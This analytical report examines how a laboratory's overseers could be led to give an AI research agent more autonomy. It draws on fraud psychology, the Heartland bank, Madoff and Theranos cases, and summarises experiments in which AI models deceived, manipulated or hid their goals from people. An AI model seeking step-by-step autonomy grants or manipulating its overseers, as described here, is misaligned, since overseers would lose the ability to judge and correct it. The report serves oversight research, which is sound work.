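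Fear of repeating an earlier mistake can also lead people to persist. In 2026 experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having dropped a promising project too early can increase later persistence with a failing one. If the laboratory once shut down a useful agent after a false alarm, its managers may wait too long the next time.

### The sequence in fraud

A fraudster can use several of these processes on the same person. The Office of Fair Trading report describes scammers who ask victims to comply in small steps so that they feel committed to sending more. A complicated scam may require the victim to decide many times to go on, as with the rising transfers at Heartland Tri-State Bank in Kansas. Still, the Exeter psychologists found that scams relied more consistently on trust, authority and strong desires than on small steps.

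The psychologists were struck by the victims who hid their plans from family or friends, and thought these people partly knew they were acting unwisely. They add that other people often help us control our emotions, so isolated people are more exposed. Their interviews can't show how common this secrecy is, but it clearly harms victims, because a friend who had sent no money and made no promises could have judged the next payment without the pressures the victim was under.

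Scammers later invent fees, such as the 30% tax in Oak and Shafiq's study, which required a victim to pay $75,000 to withdraw $250,000. The common advice to ignore sunk costs doesn't help much, because the victim doesn't believe the money is gone. If she thinks paying has a 50% chance of releasing the balance, the $75,000 payment seems to be worth $125,000.

The same reasoning would justify a second fee, and a third. After four fees of $75,000, she would have paid $300,000 to release $250,000, and each payment would have looked sensible at the time. Her mistake is to keep her estimate at 50%. Suppose an honest platform would demand another unexpected fee only 10% of the time and a fraudulent one always would. By Bayes' rule, the second demand should lower her 50% belief that the platform is honest to

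(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

At 9%, the chance of receiving $250,000 is worth less than $23,000, so she should refuse to pay. She should ignore the cost of the first fee, because she can't get it back, but the fact that nothing happened after she paid it is highly relevant evidence about the promise. An overseer needs to treat an agent's missed deadlines as evidence in the same way.

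Some victims refuse to believe evidence of the fraud even from the police, their bank and their family. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* links this denial to the money and emotion they have invested in the false promise. Some fall victim repeatedly despite such interventions, a pattern researchers call chronic fraud compliance. If victims accepted the proof, they would lose the money, the expected reward and sometimes a relationship all at once. Victims also blame themselves, according to the Exeter psychologists, and admitting the fraud would mean admitting what they see as stupidity.

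### A series of autonomy grants

The laboratory's agent might ask in January to run ten harmless experiments overnight, in March for the full list of approved reagents, in May for a purchasing account, and in July for control of the ordering agent. The July request seems small compared with May's, since the agent already buys its own supplies, but it is a large change from the previous December, when a scientist approved every experiment.

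Suppose the board accepts any request that raises the expected loss from errors and misuse by no more than 25%. Ten requests that each raise it by 25% would multiply the expected loss by about 9.3. The board might well have refused a single request that raised it that much. Nobody has to deceive the board, and a different person could have proposed each step. Standing permission rules for coding agents can accumulate in the same way, because a user can add a new rule without looking at the old ones.

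Meanwhile, the laboratory plans its staffing and its promises to funders around the night runs, and so comes to depend on the agent. After a year, few people may remember how to run the work without it. This dependence is a valid reason to hesitate before withdrawing the agent, unlike the $400,000, which the laboratory has lost whatever it decides.

Someone who understands this can create the dependence on purpose. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear-industry executive who wanted to begin building more plants before opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licences, he said, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody in their right mind would stop the industry. An AI vendor could offer free installation and connect its agent to as many of the laboratory's systems as possible before anyone decides how much autonomy it should have. Honest vendors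 have ordinary commercial reasons to do this too, so the offer is only weak evidence of bad intent.

Withdrawing autonomy also exposes people to blame. A manager who restores the sign-off after six months has to explain why she removed it, perhaps to the board that praised her for it. If she stays quiet about a few suspicious orders, the board won't have the evidence it would need to reconsider. Some fraud victims are similarly secretive, although the manager may be protecting her reputation without any encouragement from the agent.

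### When continuing is the right decision

Past investment can be a good reason to continue if it has made future work cheaper. Arkes and Blumer describe how Thomas Edison's lamp factory was running below capacity in the 1880s. Edison calculated that the existing factory could make 25% more lamps while adding only 2% to the total cost. Each extra lamp would therefore cost about 8% as much as an average one, so he could sell it in Europe for less than the average cost and still make a profit.

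The laboratory can separate Edison's reasoning from escalation by asking what a new overseer would do if she took over today. She would have all the robots, staff, contracts and records, but would not have paid for or approved any of them. She should continue the present arrangement only if its expected future benefits, minus its expected future costs, exceed those of the best alternative. The laboratory can also check whether its decision would change if the same robots, with the same prospects, had cost $40,000 or $4 million. If it would, the laboratory is responding to sunk costs.

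Suppose unsupervised night runs produce results worth $50,000 a month, with an expected loss of $20,000 from errors and misuse. Supervised runs with the same robots would produce $35,000 after paying staff, with an expected loss of $2,000. That leaves $30,000 a month without supervision and $33,000 with it, so the new overseer would restore the sign-off and keep the robots, which both arrangements use. A manager who argued that restoring supervision would waste the $400,000 would be treating the robots and the agent's autonomy as a single investment.

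Now suppose the laboratory has let its night staff go, and replacing them would cost $18,000. Restoring supervision would gain $3,000 a month, so it would take six months to recover the cost. If the project ends in four months, continuing without supervision is cheaper, provided the estimated losses are right. Letting the AI work unsupervised has made that decision harder to reverse, so even an overseer who ignores sunk costs can end up with an arrangement she would have refused at the start.

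Overseers can avoid the work of reversing a grant of autonomy only before they make the grant, by counting that work as part of the possible loss. In the earlier example, risking ten weeks to save 52 was worthwhile only if there was at least a 16% chance that the agent was trustworthy. If rebuilding the old way of working would take another eight weeks, the possible loss rises to 18 weeks and the required probability to 18/70, or about 26%.

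A real outsider would probably apply the test better than someone imagining they are one. But in Arkes and Blumer's experiment, just knowing how much a company had already spent swayed outsiders. The laboratory could therefore give its reviewer the agent's full record, including its failures and missed forecasts, and the future costs of each option. It could leave out what it paid for the robots and who approved the night runs.

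## Which institutions are exploited

A careful reviewer can do little if colleagues are free to ignore the rules. Heartland Tri-State Bank in Elkhart, Kansas, required more than one employee to complete each wire transfer. Its staff followed that rule and still sent $47.1 million of the bank's money to a romance-baiting scam.

### How Heartland lost $47.1 million

Heartland Tri-State Bank was in Elkhart, a town of about 2,000 people, and lent mainly to farmers. In March 2023 it had $139 million in assets and $13.7 million in capital, the amount it could lose before becoming insolvent. The official account of its failure is the *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG).

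The chief executive, Shan Hanes, had worked at Heartland and its predecessor for about 30 years. From January 2023 he made small cryptocurrency transactions through another bank. *Victim or Perpetrator?* (Engen, 2025) reports that someone Hanes had met on WhatsApp talked him into investing, and that the scammer's app showed promising gains. Hanes then had to invest more to "unfreeze" the gains. After emptying his own accounts, he stole $60,000 from his daughter's college fund and $40,000 from his church. He knew that cryptocurrency carried risks, and in a 2022 interview he had called awareness of it a priority for his board.

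Between May 30 and July 7, Hanes sent ten wires, each between $1.4 million and $10.3 million, from the bank to a cryptocurrency wallet in his own name, and then passed the money on. (Prosecutors counted 11 wires but gave the same total, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Former CEO of Failed Bank Sentenced to Prison* (2024).) Payments this large were strange for a farm bank. In April 2022, a month that examiners had looked at, Heartland sent 16 wires, and only one exceeded $1 million. To cover Hanes's wires, the bank drew on its credit lines and borrowed about $21 million from a federal home loan bank, which had lent it nothing in the previous three years.

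At first, each sender could wire no more than $5 million a day. Three of the first seven wires exceeded that limit by $1.7 million to $5.3 million. On June 24 the board cut the limit to $3 million and required an officer to approve every wire. The chief financial officer and other employees still approved all three wires sent after that date, which exceeded the new limit by $300,000 to $5 million.

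Engen notes that the chief financial officer was also a director and the bank's compliance officer for money-laundering rules. The person responsible for reporting suspicious transfers had therefore helped approve them. Heartland filed its first suspicious activity report on July 24, more than two weeks after the last wire.

The Federal Reserve OIG concluded that staff would not have processed the wires that ruined the bank if they had followed its policies. That is probably true of the wires Hanes actually sent, but the $5 million limit applied to each day separately, so he could have sent the whole $47.1 million in ten working days without breaking it. Three days at the limit would have been enough to wipe out the bank's capital.

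The bank did not require its board to approve large transfers. A senior regulator told the inspector general that it should have, at least when an officer requested a transfer above a set amount. Six of the nine directors came from outside the bank and did not work for Hanes. Most of those six were farmers or local business owners.

According to Engen, when Hanes had to ask people who didn't work for him, they refused. On July 5 he asked Brian Mitchell, a farmer and client, for a $12 million loan, and showed him an account on his phone that supposedly held $40 million awaiting release. Mitchell said no. The following week, Mitchell heard that Hanes had wired $12.4 million of the bank's money in three days, and he told a director. Hanes then asked the board to borrow another $18 million, which he said would bring a $20 million profit and was the only way to save the bank. The directors unanimously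 refused.

They had an easier decision than the staff, because Hanes had by then admitted investing the bank's money. But the wire requests the staff approved had named a cryptocurrency platform, so the staff also had a reason to ask questions. Interviewees thought the staff had hesitated because Hanes dominated the bank and was prominent in the town. Jim Tucker, a director, later asked Engen, "But how do you run a bank and not trust your president?" A rule that sends only the largest transfers to the board is a fair answer, since it lets staff trust the president with ordinary ones.

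Outside examiners had judged the bank's controls adequate in every examination from 2017 to 2022 and had given it an overall rating of 2, on a scale where 1 is best and 5 is worst. Their 2017 and 2022 reports called Hanes a dominant official, which is common at small banks. In 2019 they told Heartland to document that its board reviewed the wire limits every year, and it did. The records showed that the board had set limits, but not that anyone would refuse the chief executive when he broke them.

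Kansas closed the bank on July 28, at an estimated cost of $54 million to the federal deposit insurance fund. Hanes pleaded guilty to embezzlement and received a 293-month sentence.

### Why the SEC missed Madoff

Heartland's staff were asked to check their own boss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had no such excuse with Bernard Madoff, because its examiners didn't work for him and could demand his records. After Madoff confessed in December 2008, the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why the agency had not caught him. His office searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told the Senate that the agency had received six substantive complaints since 1992:

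- In 1992, people reported that a company was offering "100%" safe investments. The SEC learned that all the money went to Madoff.
- In 2000, 2001 and 2005, the agency received versions of the same complaint. The last gave about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".
- In 2003, a hedge fund manager questioned whether Madoff was trading as many options as he claimed. Hedgeweek reports that the claimed amount was $8 billion to $10 billion, and that the manager had asked some of the largest brokers, who hadn't seen that volume.
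- In 2004, examiners found another firm's internal emails, one of which explained step by step why Madoff must be misdescribing his options trading.
- In October 2005, an anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million suspected a huge scheme.
- In December 2006, a "concerned citizen" wrote that Madoff had mixed a wealthy client's assets with his firm's. The same person later added that he kept two sets of records.

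If Madoff had bought the shares he claimed, the trades would have left records outside his firm, for example at the Depository Trust Company, which tracks who holds American securities. An examiner could therefore have exposed him by asking an outside body what he held. SEC staff came close to doing this several times over 16 years.

In 1992 examiners wanted the depository's records but got them from Madoff instead of the depository. In a later examination they drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers for trading data, but never sent it because they decided the data would take too long to review. In another examination, an assistant director asked the institution through which Madoff said he cleared his trades. It replied that his account had no activity in the period. The assistant director did nothing further, and the examiners on the case testified that they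 never saw the reply. Investigators following up the 2005 complaint learned that Madoff had no options positions on a date they had asked about, and they stopped there.

The SEC teams examining Madoff stopped partly because of time. They were also inexperienced, and they looked mainly for front-running (trading ahead of clients' orders) because they understood it better than a Ponzi scheme. Two offices were examining him at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of them. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing published as *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure to Identify* (2010), Senator Richard Shelby said that impatient supervisors had ruled out the obvious next question because it would take too long or fall outside the examination's scope. He added that staff had shown Madoff more deference than they showed the people who reported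 him.

Madoff didn't need good explanations to avoid scrutiny. The Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized* quotes him attributing his returns to a "perfect 'gut feel'" for the market. According to the law firm Cooley, he said he "was astonished" that nobody followed up after asking for his depository account number.

Kotz found no evidence that personal or financial ties had influenced the examinations, or that senior officials had interfered. Removing conflicts of interest would therefore not have been enough to catch Madoff.

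### How investors relied on one another's checks

The SEC's examinations made Madoff's fraud worse. When potential investors hesitated, he told them that the agency had already examined his business, and they took its failure to find fraud as evidence that there was none.

Suppose an investor starts with a 10% suspicion that a fund is fraudulent, and that a proper check clears every honest fund but only one fraud in five. One clean check lowers the suspicion to

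(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 2%

Three independent clean checks would lower the investor's estimate of the risk to below 0.1%. If the second and third institutions approved the fund because the first had, her estimate should still be 2%. If the first institution never verified the trades, her estimate should still be 10%, however many others relied on it.

Other people's approval influenced even a sceptical adviser. Aksia, a firm that researches hedge funds, warned clients about Madoff in August 2007. *There Was No Money Machine That Could Pay These Returns* (McElhaney, 2021) quotes the firm's report, in which Aksia asked how anyone could have fooled so many people for so long, "including presumably the NASD and SEC". Aksia set out four possible explanations, from an entirely legitimate business to a fraud.

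Evidence from sources Madoff couldn't control persuaded its founder, Jim Vos. Former Madoff traders told his team that the trading Madoff's firm did for itself was barely profitable and that its balance sheet was far too small to pay the promised returns. The auditor was also implausibly small for a business handling billions of dollars. A private investigator watched its office for three weeks and found one active accountant, whose 78-year-old partner lived in Florida. ABC News' *Mets Owner Among Hedge Fund Fraud Victims* adds that the auditor's only other employee was a secretary and that the office measured 13 by 18 feet.

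Kotz found that many private firms, which had no power to demand records, looked at the same warning signs as the SEC and decided not to invest. Some banks insisted on managed accounts, which give an investor a clearer view of what a manager holds. *Madoff fraud puts focus on due diligence*, a Risk.net article, reports that Madoff is said to have refused such accounts even when this put as much as $1 billion of investment at risk. A bank could decline to invest at that point without proving fraud.

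The feeder funds that collected money for Madoff had less reason to investigate him, because a fund that discovered the fraud would have lost its income. Madoff charged the funds no management fee and said he made his money from trading commissions. Vos told McElhaney that this let the funds charge their own fees and pay large rebates to the private banks that brought in clients.

Investors without such fees faced a different problem, which *Finding Bernie Madoff* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2011) describes as free riding. Suppose 20 investors each have $1 million in a fund, the chance of fraud is 2%, and a thorough check costs $50,000 and always exposes a fraud. The check is worth $20,000 to each investor, so none of them pays for it, although it is worth $400,000 to the group. Each investor is tempted to wait for someone else to check, and to assume that someone has.

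### What Theranos's partners did not check

Theranos, a company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, claimed to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. The pharmacy chain Walgreens signed an agreement with it in July 2010 and later sold its tests to the public. Much of the detail about Walgreens comes from the *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Walgreens' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023), a filing by lawyers for customers who sued both companies. The filing presents one side's case, although it cites testimony and internal documents.

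The plaintiffs allege that Theranos told Walgreens ten drug companies had validated its technology, but supplied only three documents covering eight tests. According to the filing, Theranos also claimed to have working devices in use and tens of millions of dollars in revenue, and Walgreens verified neither claim. Kevin Hunter, a laboratory consultant hired by Walgreens, urged the company to get independent answers about the technology. Walgreens instead got a two-page report from a four-hour meeting at the Johns Hopkins medical centre. The report called the technology "novel" and "sound" after a review of Theranos's own data, and included a disclaimer that it was not an endorsement.

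Another document bore the logo of the drug company Pfizer. A prosecutor told the jury at Holmes's trial that "Pfizer did not write this" and that Pfizer had reached the opposite conclusions (Fortune, 2021). In 2008 Shane Weber, Pfizer's director of diagnostics, had reviewed a Theranos study and the company's patents and turned down a partnership (BioSpace's *Pfizer Scientist* summarises his testimony). He doesn't seem to have needed secret information, since he was an expert reading what the company gave him, with no deal already under way. Other consultants had advised Walgreens to speak to the companies that had supposedly validated the technology, and a call to Weber could have exposed the false report.

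Walgreens' finance chief said the priority was to "move extremely fast", and the plaintiffs say the company was consumed by worry that its rival CVS might make a deal first. Retail Dive, summarising reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, says executives feared that Theranos would choose another chain if they pressed Holmes too hard. That fear makes it seem risky to ask questions that might expose a bad partner.

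The filing also accuses Walgreens of sidelining Hunter and of waiving its contractual rights to investigate. Walgreens disputes that it knew about the fraud. According to Courthouse News, its lawyer told the court that there was "no smoking gun" and no direct evidence that it knew. The lesson for an overseer doesn't depend on whether Walgreens knew, because even if the company was deceived, it had a consultant telling it to check.

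The supermarket chain Safeway also signed with Theranos in 2010. Its former chief executive, Steve Burd, acknowledged "at least 100" hours of due diligence and said the company knew that nobody had tested the technology at scale, according to Dark Daily. The investment firm Partner Fund Management put in $96.1 million in 2014 after two months of due diligence, and later sued, alleging that Theranos had lied to it (Fortune (2016)). Holmes's lawyers used such admissions to argue that she had been open about the company's limits but investors hadn't listened, according to Axios' *Theranos trial reveals investors' questionable due diligence* (2021). The jury nevertheless convicted her of defrauding investors.

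A hundred hours is of little use if nobody tests the device. Even sending the same blood to Theranos and to an ordinary laboratory might not have been enough, because prosecutors said the company was secretly running tests on other manufacturers' machines. The results could have matched even if Theranos's own device didn't work. Someone from Walgreens would have had to watch that device produce the result.

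Theranos's directors and advisers included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger and the general Jim Mattis. Their reputations lent the young company credibility, according to KFF Health News' *Theranos CEO To Be Barred From Company, Pay $500K*, but none of the three had made a career in laboratory medicine. A partner who trusted Theranos because of them was relying on people with no obvious way to check a blood test. Holmes also controlled the company through shares with extra votes, until she gave up that control in the settlement described in the SEC's *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani*. Before then, a director who lost confidence in her could not have counted on shareholders to overrule her.

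### Testing the shared conditions

People who study these failures tend to name the same few causes. The table sets five of them against the three cases.

| Condition | Heartland | Madoff | Theranos and Walgreens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority in one person | Yes: staff approved their own chief executive's wires | In Madoff's firm, but not at the SEC | At Theranos; no sign of it at Walgreens |
| Borrowed credibility | Partly: good ratings and Hanes's standing in the town | Yes: investors trusted the SEC's examinations | Yes: Johns Hopkins, Pfizer and famous directors |
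| Fear of missing out | Little sign of it | Possibly among investors, but not at the SEC | Yes: Walgreens worried about CVS |
| Reviewers who gain from approval | Partly: approvers worked for Hanes | Feeder funds did; SEC examiners did not | Executives expected large profits; Hunter warned them |
| Controls that people can waive | Yes: staff ignored the wire limits | Yes: examiners dropped planned checks | Yes, according to the plaintiffs |

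Concentrating authority in one person explains Heartland well but accounts for little of the SEC's failure to catch Madoff, which came partly from authority being too scattered. One SEC office didn't know what another was doing, and a crucial reply never reached the examiners. If an institution responded to Heartland by dividing every decision among several departments, it could recreate the conditions that helped Madoff.

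The evidence strongly supports fear of missing out as an explanation only at Walgreens. Hanes seems to have been trying to recover money he had already put in, which is escalation of commitment. SEC examiners had no investment to miss out on. Vos found it hard to move clients who were earning 12% a year, but their reluctance is closer to contentment than to fear.

The evidence on reviewers who gain from approval is mixed. Feeder funds are a clear example of such reviewers. At Heartland, however, the directors were shareholders, and the wires could only hurt them. They had good reason to refuse, but the staff who approved the wires never asked them, and overseers' financial interests matter less when they don't see the decision.

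Controls that could be waived are the only condition present in all three cases, if the plaintiffs are right about Walgreens. Heartland's staff waived a control by breaking a written rule, while SEC examiners did so by deciding not to send a letter, which no rule forbade. A count of rule violations would have included Heartland's waiver but missed the SEC's.

The institutions that were deceived also kept relying on information from the person or company they were supposed to be checking. SEC staff put their doubts to Madoff and accepted his answers. Walgreens relied on documents from Theranos, and when Heartland's directors first asked about a large wire transfer, Hanes told them he was helping a young borrower. Aksia and the hedge fund manager of 2003 sought information from former employees and brokers instead. Pfizer is a partial exception, since Weber worked from Theranos's own study,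 but he knew enough about diagnostics to judge it.

### Why failures alone are misleading

These cases are famous because they ended badly, so we can't tell from them how often the same conditions do harm. Suppose fraud ruins eight of 1,000 small banks, and six of the eight had a dominant chief executive. If 750 of the 1,000 banks had one, the failure rate is 0.8% with or without a dominant chief executive, so the condition makes no difference. If only 300 had one, the rate is 2% with a dominant chief executive and about 0.3% without, so the condition is a warning sign, although 98% of the banks that have it don't fail this way.

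The people who declined may also have been less wise than they look. An investor who avoids every secretive fund with steady returns will avoid Madoff, but will also miss some honest managers who never make the news. Companies sometimes rush into a partnership with little checking and do well, and those cases don't appear in court filings.

*Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) covers 376 schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. The median scheme took in $14.7 million from about 150 investors and lasted about three years, so Madoff's was very unusual. The promised returns were often modest. At the median, schemers offered between 12% and 25% a year, and a hopeful investor could easily believe the lower figure.

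Borrowed credibility does appear in this wider sample. About 46% of the schemes either involved a tie between schemer and victims, such as a shared religion or profession, or had elderly victims. Schemes with such ties lasted longer. Schemes advertised in newspapers or on websites lasted about 40% less time than others, perhaps because the authorities could see the advertisements too. In Finland, trust in the WinCapita scheme spread to more than 10,000 victims, including chief executives and a military commander, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Lessons from a Ponzi Scheme* (2016).

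Some schemes also paid for approval by giving recruiters commissions or referral rewards, and these schemes raised about 60% more money than the others. But the factors Deason and colleagues measured explain under 2% of the variation in how much schemes raised. They also report that schemes are more common in states where people trust strangers, but chance could easily have produced that result (p = 0.13).

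All 376 were frauds that the SEC had caught, so the sample can't show what separates a fraud from an honest business. Dimmock and Gerken could make that comparison because their study included honest firms. They tested whether the mandatory disclosures of 13,853 investment advisers from 2001 to 2006 predicted which firms would defraud clients. Past violations, conflicts of interest and information about monitoring all predicted fraud. The riskiest 5% of firms accounted for 29% of the frauds and over 40% of the money lost.

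Investors had access to much of this information but seem to have made little use of it. Dimmock and Gerken found no sign that the riskier firms compensated investors with better returns or lower fees. They do not claim that the warning signs cause fraud, so banning a practice that predicts fraud might not prevent any. Investors who avoided the riskiest firms would still have been exposed to the 71% of frauds that happened elsewhere. Firm-wide frauds like Madoff's, which tend to do more damage than frauds by rogue employees, also appear harder to predict, based on a later dataset by Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018).

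Of the conditions in the table, having reviewers who gain from approval has the strongest evidence outside the famous cases. Concentrating authority in one person and allowing controls to be waived are plausible causes, but the evidence for them comes mostly from case studies.

### What an AI developer or a government might share

The scammers who ruined Heartland persuaded one man, and the bank's staff did as he asked. An AI agent, or people promoting it, might likewise need to convince only one person in an organisation. If the laboratory's engineers widen the research agent's permissions whenever the head of research tells them to, she is the only real overseer, whatever is written on the approval form. The same could be true of a developer with a powerful founder, or a ministry whose officials don't contradict the minister.

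Developers may also have reviewers who gain from approval, because employees often own shares whose value depends on releasing products. These reviewers can still judge well, as Heartland's shareholder-directors did, but a developer would be unwise to rely on their judgement alone. Competition between developers creates the fear of missing out. Governments can also fear that a rival country will get the promised benefits first.

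A government reviewer who owns no shares in the developer is safer in one respect, but can still defer too much to it. The examiners who missed Madoff's fraud had no stake in his success. They lacked expertise and time, and they deferred to Madoff, who knew more about trading than they did. A public agency examining a frontier AI system could easily be in the same situation, since its staff may depend on the developer for access, for an explanation of the results and even for the tests.

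Borrowed credibility, where an institution trusts an AI because others have approved it, may be the hardest condition to avoid. Suppose a laboratory hears that 40 hospitals let a research agent work unsupervised. That is strong evidence if each hospital ran its own trial. But if 39 of them approved the agent because the first did, the evidence comes from only one trial, and the laboratory should ask whether the first hospital checked the agent's actions in records the agent couldn't alter. If the laboratory also approves the agent, the vendor could cite it to the next customer as the forty-first approval.

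## How persuasive AI systems are with people today

Someone has to give the first approval before 40 hospitals can copy one another's. If the agent argues for that approval in its own reports, the decision depends partly on how well AI can persuade people. Researchers have tested this in several large experiments since late 2024. None of the experiments let participants give an AI more autonomy, so applying the results to overseers is again an inference.

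### A week of messages

Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed workers in romance-baiting scams, also tested whether an AI could take over the scammers' work of building trust. They told 22 participants to expect WhatsApp chats with two people over seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was instructed to deny being an AI. Both partners followed an agenda based on scam playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. Software broke the AI's messages into short bursts, added typos and delays, and prompted it to check in after a long silence.

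At the end of the week, participants trusted the AI more than the human overall (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and for feeling connected (p = 0.020). The AI also scored higher on reliability and trust in online communication, but those differences could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.076 and 0.085). On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of its participants to do so, compared with 18% for the human.

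With 22 people, that is about ten who obliged the AI against four who obliged the human. The paper's main text describes this difference as significant but reports no test for it. Everyone received both requests, so the strength of the result depends on how many people obliged both. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03 if all four people who obliged the human also obliged the AI, and about 0.18 if none of them did. The finding on compliance is therefore less firm than the finding on trust.

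The two requests also differed in the app recommended and the pretext given. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some participants may have had more use for the productivity app. The human partners came from the lead author's university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs. Gressel and colleagues expect that real scammers, with months of practice and much more to lose, would do better. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out for lack of time or interest, so the results exclude anyone who left because a partner bored them.

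The AI may have won partly because it was available. It had no other work to do, and participants sent it 70–80% of all their messages. One participant called it "almost addictive". An overseer could face the same imbalance, because an agent that writes reports every day gets far more of her attention than a colleague who raises doubts once a month.

Participants also thought the AI was a person. A few suspected it was an AI, but nearly all of them believed it when it denied this. The scientist knows the agent is software, so made-up stories about hobbies and a lonely childhood would do little to persuade her to grant its request.

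### AI against paid persuaders

An AI can fairly easily out-persuade university staff who have no stake in the outcome. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) paid its human persuaders for success. The study gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and paid them for correct answers. Some people worked alone. Others chatted during the quiz with a partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who was told to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. They knew that their partner could be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

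| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid humans | Working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the answer when the persuader argued for the correct one | 88.6% | 85.1% | – |
| Chose the answer when the persuader argued for the wrong one | 45.7% | 35.4% | – |
| Accuracy with truthful persuasion | 82.4% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
| Accuracy with deceptive persuasion | 55.1% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

When Claude argued for wrong answers, people got 45.7% of the questions wrong. People working alone got about 30% wrong, so Claude's deception lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Paid humans arguing for wrong answers lowered it by about 8. Claude was also more persuasive than the paid humans when arguing for the right answer, but by a smaller margin.

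Claude's advantage over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, which would leave it at roughly 4 points by the tenth. Almost all of the decline came from the questions on which Claude was deceptive. After a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% sure of the correct answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their compliance on later questions averaged 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference to later compliance.

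This helps overseers who can recognise a bad argument. Someone who knows the answer to a trivia question can spot a false one at once and become more careful. The scientist can likewise spot false claims about chemistry, but she won't know for years whether the agent was right about the treatment, so she may never learn from a false promise about it to trust the agent less.

The reason Claude did better is less clear. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans. It also used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", the only feature of its style that statistically accounted for part of its advantage. The analysis only counted words, so something else associated with these words may explain the result. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that Liu and colleagues tested in a second study, used such words even more often but was not significantly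 more persuasive than the humans overall. It did beat them at deception, though the comparison used the human persuaders from the first study.

### Assistants with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people an AI assistant without telling them whose interests it served. Each participant worked through three hypothetical problems, either about purchases or about emotional matters such as a conflict with someone. Every problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The researchers randomly assigned each person an assistant that tried to help, one with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, or one with the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics to use.

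In the emotional problems, 12.8% of decisions moved towards a harmful option with the helpful assistant, compared with 42.3% and 41.5% with the two manipulative ones. In the financial problems, about 60% did with the manipulative assistants. The paper gives two figures for the helpful assistant in the financial problems, 35.8% in its summary and 28.3% in its results, so the manipulative assistants increased the share by between 24 and 33 percentage points.

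These effects are large, but the participants had nothing to lose, and people may defer to an assistant more readily about an invented purchase than about their own savings. Giving the assistant psychological tactics made almost no difference to people's decisions. An assistant with only a goal did as much harm as one that also had instructions for manipulating people, and most people who used either one found it helpful. An overseer who searches an agent's proposals for flattery or false urgency could therefore miss the influence altogether.

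A much larger experiment supports this. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Some chatted with an AI that had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive, and others with one that had the same goal but instructions to use manipulative techniques. A control group read information cards that favoured one side.

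The first three rows of the table show how many of the people who began on the opposite side switched. The last three show how many put up money from a bonus they believed was theirs.

| | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched to the promoted supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
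| Invested a bonus in their chosen strategy | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Donated to a policy campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Paid for a trial of the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

For the AI told to manipulate, the odds ratios for switching sides were 3.4 in finance, 2.1 in public policy and 1.4 in health. The AI had less effect on what people did with their bonus money than on their opinions. It produced a clear increase in the money task only in finance, and even there the increase was about ten percentage points, with around a pound or a dollar at stake.

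The finance experiment also comes closest to testing a promised benefit, since the AI often argued for a fund with high expected returns. But it argued just as often for the safe fund, so the results can't show that large promises are especially persuasive. And because the AI was compared with cards, they can't show that it persuades better than a financial adviser would. Conversation may just hold people's attention longer than cards do. The AI did poorly in the health experiment, probably partly because the cards there, which the researchers presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive.

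Akbulut and colleagues also used another AI to count manipulative techniques in the conversations about public policy. They looked for eight techniques, including false promises. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and attacks on outsiders. The AI told to manipulate used at least one technique in 30.3% of its messages, compared with 8.8% for the AI given only a goal. Yet the two changed people's minds on policy about equally often. People were less likely to shift to the AI's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt.

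### Facts, truth and personal data

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. The most persuasive ordinary model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points on average. Talking to an AI moved opinion 41–52% more than reading a 200-word message written by one. A month later, 36–42% of the original effect remained.

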